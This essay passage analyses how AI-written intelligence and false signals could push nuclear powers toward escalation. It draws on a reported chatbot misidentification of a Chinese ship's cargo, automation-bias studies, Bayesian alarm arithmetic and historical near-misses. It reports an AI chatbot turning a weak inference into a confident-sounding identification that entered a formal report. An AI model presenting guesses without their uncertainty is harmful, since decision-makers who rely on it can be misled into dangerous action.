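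On the available evidence, an AI error nearly caused an armed boarding. The boarding would probably have led to a serious diplomatic crisis. War was possible but much less likely. The harm was still potentially unbounded, because two nuclear powers could have escalated a fight at sea to any level, even if it began with a misread manifest.

### How a guess loses its uncertainty

A chatbot's model writes an answer by calculating a likely continuation of the question and any material supplied with it. The answer can be just as fluent when the evidence is thin as when it is strong. An analyst who asks an open question in a chat window may remember this and treat the answer as a lead. Problems start when someone puts the answer into a document that people trust for other reasons.

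Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which can be used to enrich uranium or to package food. A chatbot might first answer that the pumps "could be suitable for" enrichment, then write "consistent with" when the analyst asks for a summary. The heading of the finished report refers to nuclear components, and the officer who briefs the commander reads out the heading. The commander then hears a possibility stated as fact, even though nobody has lied or been especially careless.

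AI can write a false report that appears to meet the American intelligence standards that should prevent one. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets these standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and use fixed terms for probability. "Likely", for example, means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. Readers who know these rules reasonably assume that somebody has followed them, but AI can supply the right headings and probability terms without anyone having done the work behind them. Polish is also much weaker evidence of care than it was when a polished report took a trained person some time to write, and the writing often exposed gaps in the argument.

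Schuler similarly notes that the familiar format of the report on the Chinese ship apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Later readers could not see that a chatbot had made the crucial identification. They may also have been impressed that the conclusion drew on both public records and secret intercepts, which seemed to give it two kinds of support. But the chatbot had connected the two, and if neither source identified the cargo as nuclear by itself, the chatbot's inference was the only evidence for the claim.

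Uncertainty is especially important when analysts are looking for something rare, because even an accurate AI tool can then be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose one in 1,000 ships near Iran carries nuclear components, and a tool flags 90 per cent of those ships but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 ships, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so a flagged ship would have only a 90 in 1,089 chance, or about 8 per cent, of carrying nuclear components. A report saying only that AI analysis had identified nuclear components on a ship would not tell the commander that the ship probably carries none.

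People can drop uncertainty from a story without any help from AI, as coverage of the incident shows. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a long passage of CNN's story, in which officials examined the analyst's report and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst found it. Brittiney V speculates that words such as "Iran" and "nuclear" biased the model towards the most dramatic answer, then adds, "That is what happened," although nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer. Readers of a news story can at least look up the original, but readers of a classified report may not have access to the intercepts behind it.

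### Why people accept a machine's answer

The analyst's part in the incident looks like automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Some people show the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

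The US Army's Patriot air-defence system made deadly identification errors in 2003, long before today's chatbots. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

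People suspected a Patriot again after a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine called this the general consensus, but noted that anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Because the cause is disputed, the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

The Patriot crews had very little time to question what their screens showed, but the people who read the report on the Chinese ship had long enough to plan an operation and get aircraft into the air. Lack of time therefore explains less of what happened in 2026, which probably had more to do with trust in the report's format.

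*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) describes the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

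Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability and how the adviser was described. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effects may differ in size among trained officers. The pattern is still worrying for an organisation that gives chatbots to its whole workforce, because many of its members will know a little about AI and trust it too much.

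In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence. This suggests that the damage in the ship incident could have started with the chatbot's first answer, if its wording showed no doubt.

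In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. This seems to conflict with Horowitz and Kahn's finding that bias levels off among the most knowledgeable, though their experiment measured trust in advice rather than how people rate their own work. Together, the two studies are still a reason not to rely on training alone.

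Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't establish whether confidence affected critical thinking or the reverse.

In all of this research, people knew they were dealing with AI. So did the special operations analyst, but the officers who received the report apparently did not, since officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated. Those officers trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Warning them about automation bias would have done little good unless someone had also told them where the report came from.

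### Where AI enters American military analysis

The military has good reasons to want AI in intelligence work. Fortune (2024) reported that before chatbots became popular, a Silicon Valley firm used AI to analyze unclassified data about fentanyl trafficking for US intelligence agencies, and that the results were far better than those of human-only analysis. Officials told CNN that the US must not fall behind in case it has to fight China.

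In January 2026 Hegseth released the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, meant to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, it covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target. It also includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. According to a memo quoted by The Jerusalem Post, three million civilian and military personnel are to get leading AI models "at all classification levels". A chatbot that works with secret material can combine an intercept with a public shipping record, as the chatbot in the ship incident did.

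Hegseth announced the strategy with a promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The Pentagon also has older principles that require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN's sources said different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. One source said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In their letter, the senators complain that the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles.

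That letter also concerns a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, where an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Palantir, which makes the targeting software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India. If the press reports are right, nobody corrected the outdated data in time, whereas the error about the ship was a false identification produced by a chatbot.

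Both errors needed a person to catch them, and such people may be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who expects AI to spread through intelligence systems near nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. With AI, an organisation can produce many more reports without having any more people to check them.

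Proposals for keeping AI out of nuclear war usually focus on the launch decision, which several governments have pledged to leave to humans. The ship incident would not have broken such a pledge, because nobody was considering a nuclear launch and people made every decision, from the analyst who asked the question to the commanders who sent up the aircraft. Biddle stresses that the AI nearly misled the United States while under direct human supervision. A president deciding whether to launch would also rely on reports about what the enemy was doing, and AI could write those reports without breaking the pledge.

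The framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI, went further. It required a human role in decisions about using nuclear weapons and barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum. A warning of that kind on the report about the Chinese ship might have led someone to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

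## Why the same false signal is more dangerous in a crisis

American forces were already fighting Iran when they received the false report about the Chinese ship, so a cargo of nuclear components would have seemed less surprising than in peacetime. It is rational to give more credence to a warning that fits the circumstances, and Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate exactly how much more.

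### What an alarm means in peacetime and in a crisis

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of an event before new evidence arrives. The odds after the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the event is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not real.

The numbers in this example are invented. A sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000, or about once every fourteen months. An alarm is therefore 9,500 times as likely in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one (0.95 divided by 0.0001).

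In a quiet month, the chance of an attack in any given hour might be 1 in 100 million. An alarm that multiplies the odds by 9,500 raises that chance to only about 1 in 10,500, so the alarm is almost certainly false. In a severe crisis, the chance might be 1 in 1,000 per hour, or roughly 15 per cent over a week. The same alarm from the same sensor then turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into about 9.5 to 1, which is a 90 per cent chance of attack.

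| Evidence | Chance of attack in a quiet month | Chance of attack in a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 10,500 | 90 per cent |
| One alarm, while a second independent sensor stays silent | 1 in 210,000 | 32 per cent |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 47 per cent | over 99.99 per cent |
| Alarms from two sensors fed by the same false data | 1 in 10,500 | 90 per cent |

The second sensor is as good as the first, so it would miss a real attack only 5 per cent of the time. Its silence is therefore strong evidence against an attack. In a quiet month, that would be enough to dismiss the alarm, but in the crisis it lowers the chance of attack only to about 32 per cent.

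If the same false data feed both sensors, the second alarm adds no evidence of an attack, but an officer who believes the sensors are independent will still become almost certain of one. Even a partial connection makes the second alarm much weaker evidence. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the chance of attack after both alarms in the quiet month is about 1 in 1,100, compared with 47 per cent if the sensors were independent.

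The example overstates the sensor's reliability in a crisis because it assumes that false alarms are no more common then than in peacetime. Opponents jam and spoof each other's equipment, commanders lower the threshold for releasing a report, and forgers can time a false signal to arrive during the crisis. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, an alarm in the crisis would mean a 49 per cent chance of attack, and an officer who still relied on the peacetime false-alarm rate would be much too confident. AI systems may have the same problem. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises on which to train them, so a system that performs well on other data could misread the signals in a crisis.

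The prior is the least certain of these numbers, because nobody can measure the hourly chance of a nuclear attack. Officers judge by their sense of how bad things are rather than calculating it, and false information can change that sense too. A forged image of empty missile garrisons could move an analyst most of the way from the table's middle column to its right-hand column before any alarm sounds.

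### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that believes an attack is likely has a reason to strike first only if it would gain more by striking than by waiting. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied a situation in which neither side wants a war but each fears that the other will start one. He compared it to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

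Schelling found that such fears need not feed on each other when both players are calculating. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident. If that chance is 20 per cent for each, a side expects 0.64 from a policy of waiting and 0.4 from attacking, so both wait. If it is 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

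Each side's decision changes abruptly when the apparent danger reaches 50 per cent. Below that point, each side can see that the other has no good reason to strike first, so neither has anything further to fear. A false signal that raised the apparent danger from 10 to 30 per cent would change neither side's decision, but one that raised it from 40 to 60 per cent would reverse it.

The threshold also depends on how much a side gains from surprise. If a side would gain only 0.1 from a successful surprise attack and lose only 0.1 from being surprised, the danger would have to reach 90 per cent before attacking made sense. This is the mathematical case for weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* recommended survivable forces partly as protection against false alarms and "mischief-inspired" attacks, a category that would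 now include forgeries.

Fear can compound in two ways. The first is through nervousness. A burglar who sees a householder's hand shaking becomes more likely to shoot, which frightens the householder further. The second affects even calm people, through their warning systems. A system can miss an attack by mistaking an aircraft for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by making the opposite mistake. For a given system, requiring less evidence before responding makes missed attacks rarer but false alarms more common. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly require less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its own requirement for evidence.

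This process either settles at a higher level of danger or escalates out of control, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Both sides would often be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence. But neither can easily check that the other has done so, because the standard depends largely on instructions and on how long an officer will wait.

Nobody has measured how strongly real states react, so the model can't predict when a crisis would run out of control. But its assumption that militaries lower their standards for issuing a warning in a crisis is realistic. As a small example, an American instruction lets the commander of a regional site halve the number of actions needed to release a report during a crisis or war.

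### Using weapons before losing them

In Schelling's terms, a state has the strongest incentive to strike first when waiting could mean losing its nuclear weapons or the means of commanding them. Posen described this pressure when he imagined NATO sinking Soviet submarines. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has studied how an opponent could create this pressure unintentionally.

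*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) is about entanglement, in which one system serves both nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite, for example, may carry orders to both missile submarines and tank brigades. Acton calls a conventional strike on such a system an "incidental attack" when its purpose is to win the conventional war and the damage to nuclear command is a by-product. He thinks the danger is growing because conventional weapons can reach more of these systems, American nuclear command relies more on shared equipment than it once did, and cost-cutting has left it with fewer spares.

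*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) also describes two ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use even if the victim's weapons were safe. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim mistakes a strike on its early-warning satellites for the start of a nuclear attack. In the "damage-limitation window", the victim worries that it will soon lose the sensors it needs to limit the harm from a nuclear war, which gives it a reason to act while it still has them.

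In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two large Russian early-warning radars, at Armavir and Orsk. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024) says the Armavir radar could probably also detect some of the conventional missiles Ukraine was firing, which may explain that attack. The Orsk radar was too far away to play any part in the war. American officials feared that Moscow would see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent, and they raised the matter with Kyiv, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

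The loss of a radar makes every later false alarm harder to dismiss. In the worked example, the chance of attack fell from 90 to 32 per cent because a second sensor detected nothing. A wrecked radar also detects nothing, but that isn't evidence against an attack, so the officer is left with the 90 per cent estimate. Russia has other radars and satellites, and Acton judged that the strikes probably did little harm to the system as a whole. He was more concerned that Moscow might expect further attacks or believe that Washington had ordered the strikes.

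About two weeks after the strikes, Russia had not visibly responded. Acton thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons because that would have been far out of proportion, and that if it did react, it would more likely make threats or raise its alert level. This one case of restraint is only modest evidence against the theory, since only some of the radars were attacked and no false alarm is known to have followed. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov believe that politicians and officers underestimate the danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

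### Too little time and too much information

The analysis so far depends on people being able to weigh the evidence in front of them. In their October 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin doubt that leaders could do so in a nuclear crisis, even if all their information were correct. One reason is psychic numbing: feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths can feel like little more than a statistic. Another is that attention is narrow, so leaders may focus on the vivid, immediate goals of stopping an attack or saving troops and overlook the famine, ruined harvests and collapse of health care that would later affect far more people.

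*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes Slovic's survey experiments on numbing, in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States was going to win on the ground but lose some troops, and a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner. In one group, 31.6 per cent preferred a strike expected to kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. In the other group, where the strike would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent preferred it.

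The researchers then showed everyone both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The framing of the benefit also mattered. People were more willing to save 8,000 troops when this reduced American losses from 8,000 to zero than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000.

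The participants were members of the public with no deadline, no alarm to verify and no responsibility for the result. The experiments are good evidence that people judge nuclear options by comparison, but they did not test time pressure or AI. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that experts are not immune, and that fast timelines and technical briefings could make the problem worse. That is plausible but unproven, and it would matter a great deal after a false warning, when a president has minutes to choose from a list of retaliatory strikes and the smallest may look like the restrained choice.

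AI can add to the pressure simply by producing more material. Suppose a team needs ten minutes to check a report and can therefore check six an hour. If thirty arrive in an hour, it must either leave twenty-four unchecked or spend only two minutes on each. The team may then miss a forgery that it would have caught when fewer reports were arriving.

More accurate information can also cause trouble. In an example from Slovic and Lin, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during an exercise, but without the context that would make this harmless, a worried official takes it for a possible preparation to attack.

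AI could also reduce this danger. Messmer notes that it can recognise patterns in sensor data faster than people, which could leave leaders more time to decide. If military staffs use that time to check a warning, they are more likely to catch a false signal. The benefit disappears if they use it to act sooner, or if the other side's missiles have become faster in the meantime.

### The submarine B-59

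The best-known example of a commander misreading a signal in a nuclear crisis occurred on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers in the Atlantic were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, which are loud but do little damage, to tell it to surface. Washington had informed Moscow about these signals a few days earlier, but the submarine's officers apparently never received the explanation. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear-armed torpedo.

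Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard B-59, described the scene decades later. The batteries were almost flat, the air was foul and extremely hot, and the crew had been unable to reach Moscow. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that a war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

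Most popular versions go further, saying that three officers had to agree before the torpedo could be fired and that Arkhipov alone voted no. Orlov described a captain who lost his temper and then consulted two colleagues, not a formal vote. Some other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order. Former officers have also disagreed about whether their instructions allowed a captain to use the weapon without permission from Moscow.

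In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and fired past the conning tower. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived at once, and that nobody below would then have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been aiming at the submarine or beside it.

Both accounts agree that officers cut off from their superiors heard or saw what looked like an attack when they had good reason to expect one. In a quiet month, the same explosions would have seemed puzzling or insulting. It is uncertain whether anyone came close to firing the torpedo, and even less certain what Washington would have done if Savitsky had sunk a destroyer. The common claim that Arkhipov saved the world therefore rests on one man's memory and a good deal of guesswork, but there is much better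 evidence that B-59's crew could have mistaken a signal for an attack.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. This case is less ambiguous because the navy's investigators could compare what the crew believed with what the ship's computers recorded.

The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. An operator on the ship reported a radio identification code that the navy associated with those fighters, probably because his equipment had picked up another aircraft still on the ground. The airliner was broadcasting a civilian code and climbing steadily along a normal route, but some of the ship's crew told the captain, Will Rogers,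 that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter would. The airliner did not answer warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive. Rogers fired less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane's height and speed correctly, but crew members under stress misread the data. This was the reverse of automation bias. The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they already expected, a pattern they called "scenario fulfillment". The gunboats and the F-14s had reasonably raised the crew's prior that the plane was hostile, but the crew also let that prior change what they took the evidence to be, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

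Fourteen months before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The navy faulted the Stark's officers for failing to defend it. Captains in the Gulf had learned that waiting too long could kill their crews, so they had a strong reason to accept weaker evidence of an attack.

The fight with the gunboats seems to have contributed to the error at least as much as time pressure did. The frigate USS Sides was nearby and tracked the same airliner, but its captain, David Carlson, decided that the plane was not a threat. He was under less strain because his ship was not in the gun battle.

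### When a crisis makes leaders more careful

A crisis also gives people a strong reason to be careful, because a mistake could be fatal. The day of the B-59 incident is good evidence for this too. That morning, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy held back. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, so a reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for a decision he had not made.

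Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East on the same day. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. They did not treat it as the start of an attack, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

Eleven years later, during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, recalled that some of those present wanted to respond with military measures, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond. General Perroots made a similar choice on the Western side in 1983. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, the players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations, though delay in a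 game has no real consequences.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from very few cases and is biased. If a crisis had ended in nuclear war, few historians would be left to study it, so the surviving record tends to make leaders look prudent. The cases still show that national leaders often refuse to act on a provocation, even a real one, when they have time to think about where it could lead.

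Kennedy had hours to decide about the U-2, and Brezhnev had at least as long in 1973. Both had advisers around them and forces that would survive a day's delay. Savitsky and Rogers thought their crews might die within minutes. The difference suggests that national leaders usually act cautiously when they can wait without losing much and the proposed response would obviously risk a major war. A commander on the spot is more likely to act out of fear when the danger seems to be already under way and nobody more senior is within reach.

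A deepfake of a foreign president is less alarming than its fame suggests, at least if it appears when governments can still telephone each other. A false AI-written report telling a ship's captain to expect an attack within the hour is more dangerous, even though hardly anyone would see it. Caution doesn't fully protect against escalation. A leader who decides to wait before striking may disperse the missile launchers in the meantime to keep them safe, which can look to the other side very much like preparing to fire.

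## How the other side's response can turn an error into a war

In the hypothetical border war, one side believed the forged clip and moved its missile launchers, and the general's government went on alert in response. Each side sees what the other does but not why, so to the side that believed the clip, the alert seems to confirm that an attack is coming.

Almost any government would go on alert if its neighbour's launchers left their bases at night during a war, whether or not it was planning an attack. By Bayes' rule, the alert should therefore barely change the odds that it is planning one. But officials who do not know that they are reacting to a forgery may count the clip and the alert as two independent signs of attack, even though the clip led to the alert. Their next precaution will then seem to confirm the fears of the general's government in the same way.

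The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of such spirals in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises his argument that biases distort how leaders interpret an opponent's intentions, so hostility can grow from harmless beginnings. Leaders tend to assume that the other side knows they mean no harm, so they take a hostile reply for aggression when it may come from fear. They also tend to see the other side's behaviour as more planned and centrally controlled than it is, which makes them slow to suspect an accident.

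Jervis did not think every conflict was a spiral. If an opponent is planning to attack, restraint may encourage it, as critics of appeasement in the 1930s have argued. A higher alert could deter that opponent but provoke one that was only frightened, and leaders often cannot tell from an ambiguous military move which kind they face.

### Replies that grow and replies that die out

Jervis returned to the subject with Jason Healey in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). The paper defines stability as negative feedback, in which moving a system one way produces pressure that pushes it back. Under positive feedback, movement one way leads to more movement in the same direction.

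Suppose the first mistaken act measures 10 on some scale of hostility, and each reply is a fixed multiple of the act before it.

| Multiple | First act | 1st reply | 5th reply | 10th reply | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 24.9 | 61.9 | None |

If the multiple is below 1, the total can never exceed the size of the first act divided by one minus the multiple. At 0.8, an error of size 10 leads to a total of at most 50, and an error of size 1 to at most 5. At 1 or above, the total has no limit, and the size of the error hardly matters. With a multiple of 1.2, an error a tenth as large would reach the same level of hostility about thirteen replies later.

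The exchange can escalate even if both governments believe they are holding back. Suppose each replies with only 80 per cent of the force it thinks the other has used, but fear makes every act look 50 per cent larger than intended. Each reply is then 1.2 times as large as the act it answers (0.8 × 1.5).

One government can also stop the escalation on its own. If one side always replies with 1.5 times what it receives and the other with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the hostility by 0.9, and the exchange slowly dies out. But the restrained side has to accept repeated blows larger than its own, which is hard to defend to an angry public.

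This model can't be used to forecast a crisis, because real military acts have no common scale and a government's multiple can change abruptly, for example when an attack kills civilians. But it does show why the size of a false signal is a poor predictor of the damage it may do, and why an explanation that makes an act look smaller to the other side can matter as much as restraint.

### Two stray missiles in 2022

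On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and landed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the country, where it damaged some property but killed nobody. Pakistan's military had tracked it, and announced the next day that a high-speed object had arrived from India. On 11 March, India expressed regret and said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. India later dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures.

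Pakistan protested, asked why India had not told it immediately, and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant. But Pakistan did not fire back. News reports based on unnamed sources said Pakistan had prepared a similar missile but held off because something about the launch looked wrong. A single unarmed missile made little sense as an attack, and no other Indian forces were moving. The two armies had also largely observed a ceasefire along their disputed border in Kashmir for a year.

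The same kind of missile was much more alarming in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani airbases during four days of fighting. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the one heading for the Nur Khan base carried a nuclear warhead. He had political reasons to dramatise the episode, but his point about timing is sound, and an accidental launch that week would have looked the same as the deliberate ones.

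In the second case, on 15 November 2022, a missile killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine with missiles. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had struck Poland, and later withdrew the story. President Zelensky also blamed Russia and called for a response. Polish officials described the missile as Russian-made, which was true but misleading, since Ukraine's air defences also used Soviet-designed missiles.

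Poland raised the readiness of some military units and considered requesting formal NATO consultations, but took no action against Russia. Within hours, President Biden said the missile was unlikely to have been launched from Russia, given its trajectory. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Russia had denied responsibility from the start. NATO governments had little reason to believe that denial, but they could check it against their own radar data and the wreckage.

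In both cases, the government whose territory was hit waited for facts before using force, so there was almost no military response and the incident did not escalate. Waiting carried relatively little risk because only one missile had fallen, the damage was small, and neither Pakistan nor Poland expected to lose its forces within the hour. Two successes under these conditions are weak evidence about what would happen during a war between nuclear powers.

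India also knew at once that it had made a mistake, so it could explain. A government that disperses its launchers because of a forged clip of a rival general making a threat thinks it is responding sensibly to a real danger, so it sees no mistake to admit. Its opponent may never hear of the clip. Explaining honestly that the launchers moved in response to the general's threat could even make matters worse, because it would sound to the general's government like an invented pretext.

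### Evidence for firebreaks

A spiral may also stop because the next reply would cross a firebreak, such as the line between conventional and nuclear weapons on Kahn's ladder. If firebreaks are real, people should respond to the kind of weapon used as well as to the damage it does. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment on Americans, published in 2019. They described attacks that caused the same casualties or financial losses, but varied whether the attack was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear strike.

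More people were willing to respond militarily to physical attacks than to comparable cyberattacks, according to a Good Authority article about the experiment. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, notes that the reason is unclear, because cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects. The scale of a cyberattack also seems to affect how people respond.

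This suggests an error is less likely to start a spiral if the side that believes it responds with a cyber operation, because the other side's reply will probably be weaker than the damage alone would justify. The firebreak gives less protection against a false report of a missile strike, because people who believe the report think the other side has already used physical force. The survey measured what the public would support, and leaders may judge differently, especially if they know more about the attack.

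No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but public support for this restraint depends on the alternatives, as Slovic's surveys about an imaginary war with Iran showed. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, which reports the surveys, notes that support for nuclear use may also change with the expected losses from continuing to fight with conventional weapons. When Truman decided to drop atomic bombs on Japan, the war was already the most lethal in history and many Americans wanted revenge for Pearl Harbor. Support for restraint may therefore weaken as a war becomes bloodier, which is also when each side's retaliation is likely to grow.

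Modern weapons also make the line between conventional and nuclear war harder to see. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) considers further mixing of conventional and nuclear systems inevitable in current conditions. One of its examples is Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian long-range bomber bases. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack reduced Russia's nuclear forces. Russia continued its conventional bombardment of Ukraine and did not use nuclear weapons, which is evidence that the firebreak can survive even a serious attack on nuclear forces.

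### How people behave in nuclear wargames

Wargames can show how groups make decisions when they have to argue over a plan. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on nuclear command, a three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams, held at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

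In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took it over. In the second, it invaded the team's country and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave teams one of four briefings about the NC3 systems through which each side commanded its nuclear weapons:

- One group heard that it could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command with a cyberattack, and that the neighbour could do the same to it.
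- Another could attack the neighbour's command but was safe itself.
- A third was vulnerable but had no such weapon.
- The last had neither the weapon nor the vulnerability.

None of the teams that were only vulnerable used nuclear weapons in either scenario, although many analysts had expected vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear of losing control of their weapons. Several players said they were not sure their own weapons would work, and most of them saw this as a reason for caution.

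Teams with the cyber weapon were more dangerous. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of teams with the weapon and no vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of teams with both. No team without the weapon did. Among teams with the weapon, 82 per cent of those without the vulnerability and 92 per cent of those with it attacked the neighbour's nuclear command in that scenario. Slightly more than 30 per cent of teams without the weapon also included such an attack in their plans. Many players thought a cyber attack was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert.

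This is worrying because the neighbour would probably see the cyberattack as far more serious than the team does. The team may regard it as a discreet way to prevent a nuclear launch, but the neighbour would find that it can no longer command its missiles and would have to wonder whether further attacks will follow. Of the 43 teams whose written plans included attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyberattack with strikes by other means, so the neighbour's fear would often have been justified.

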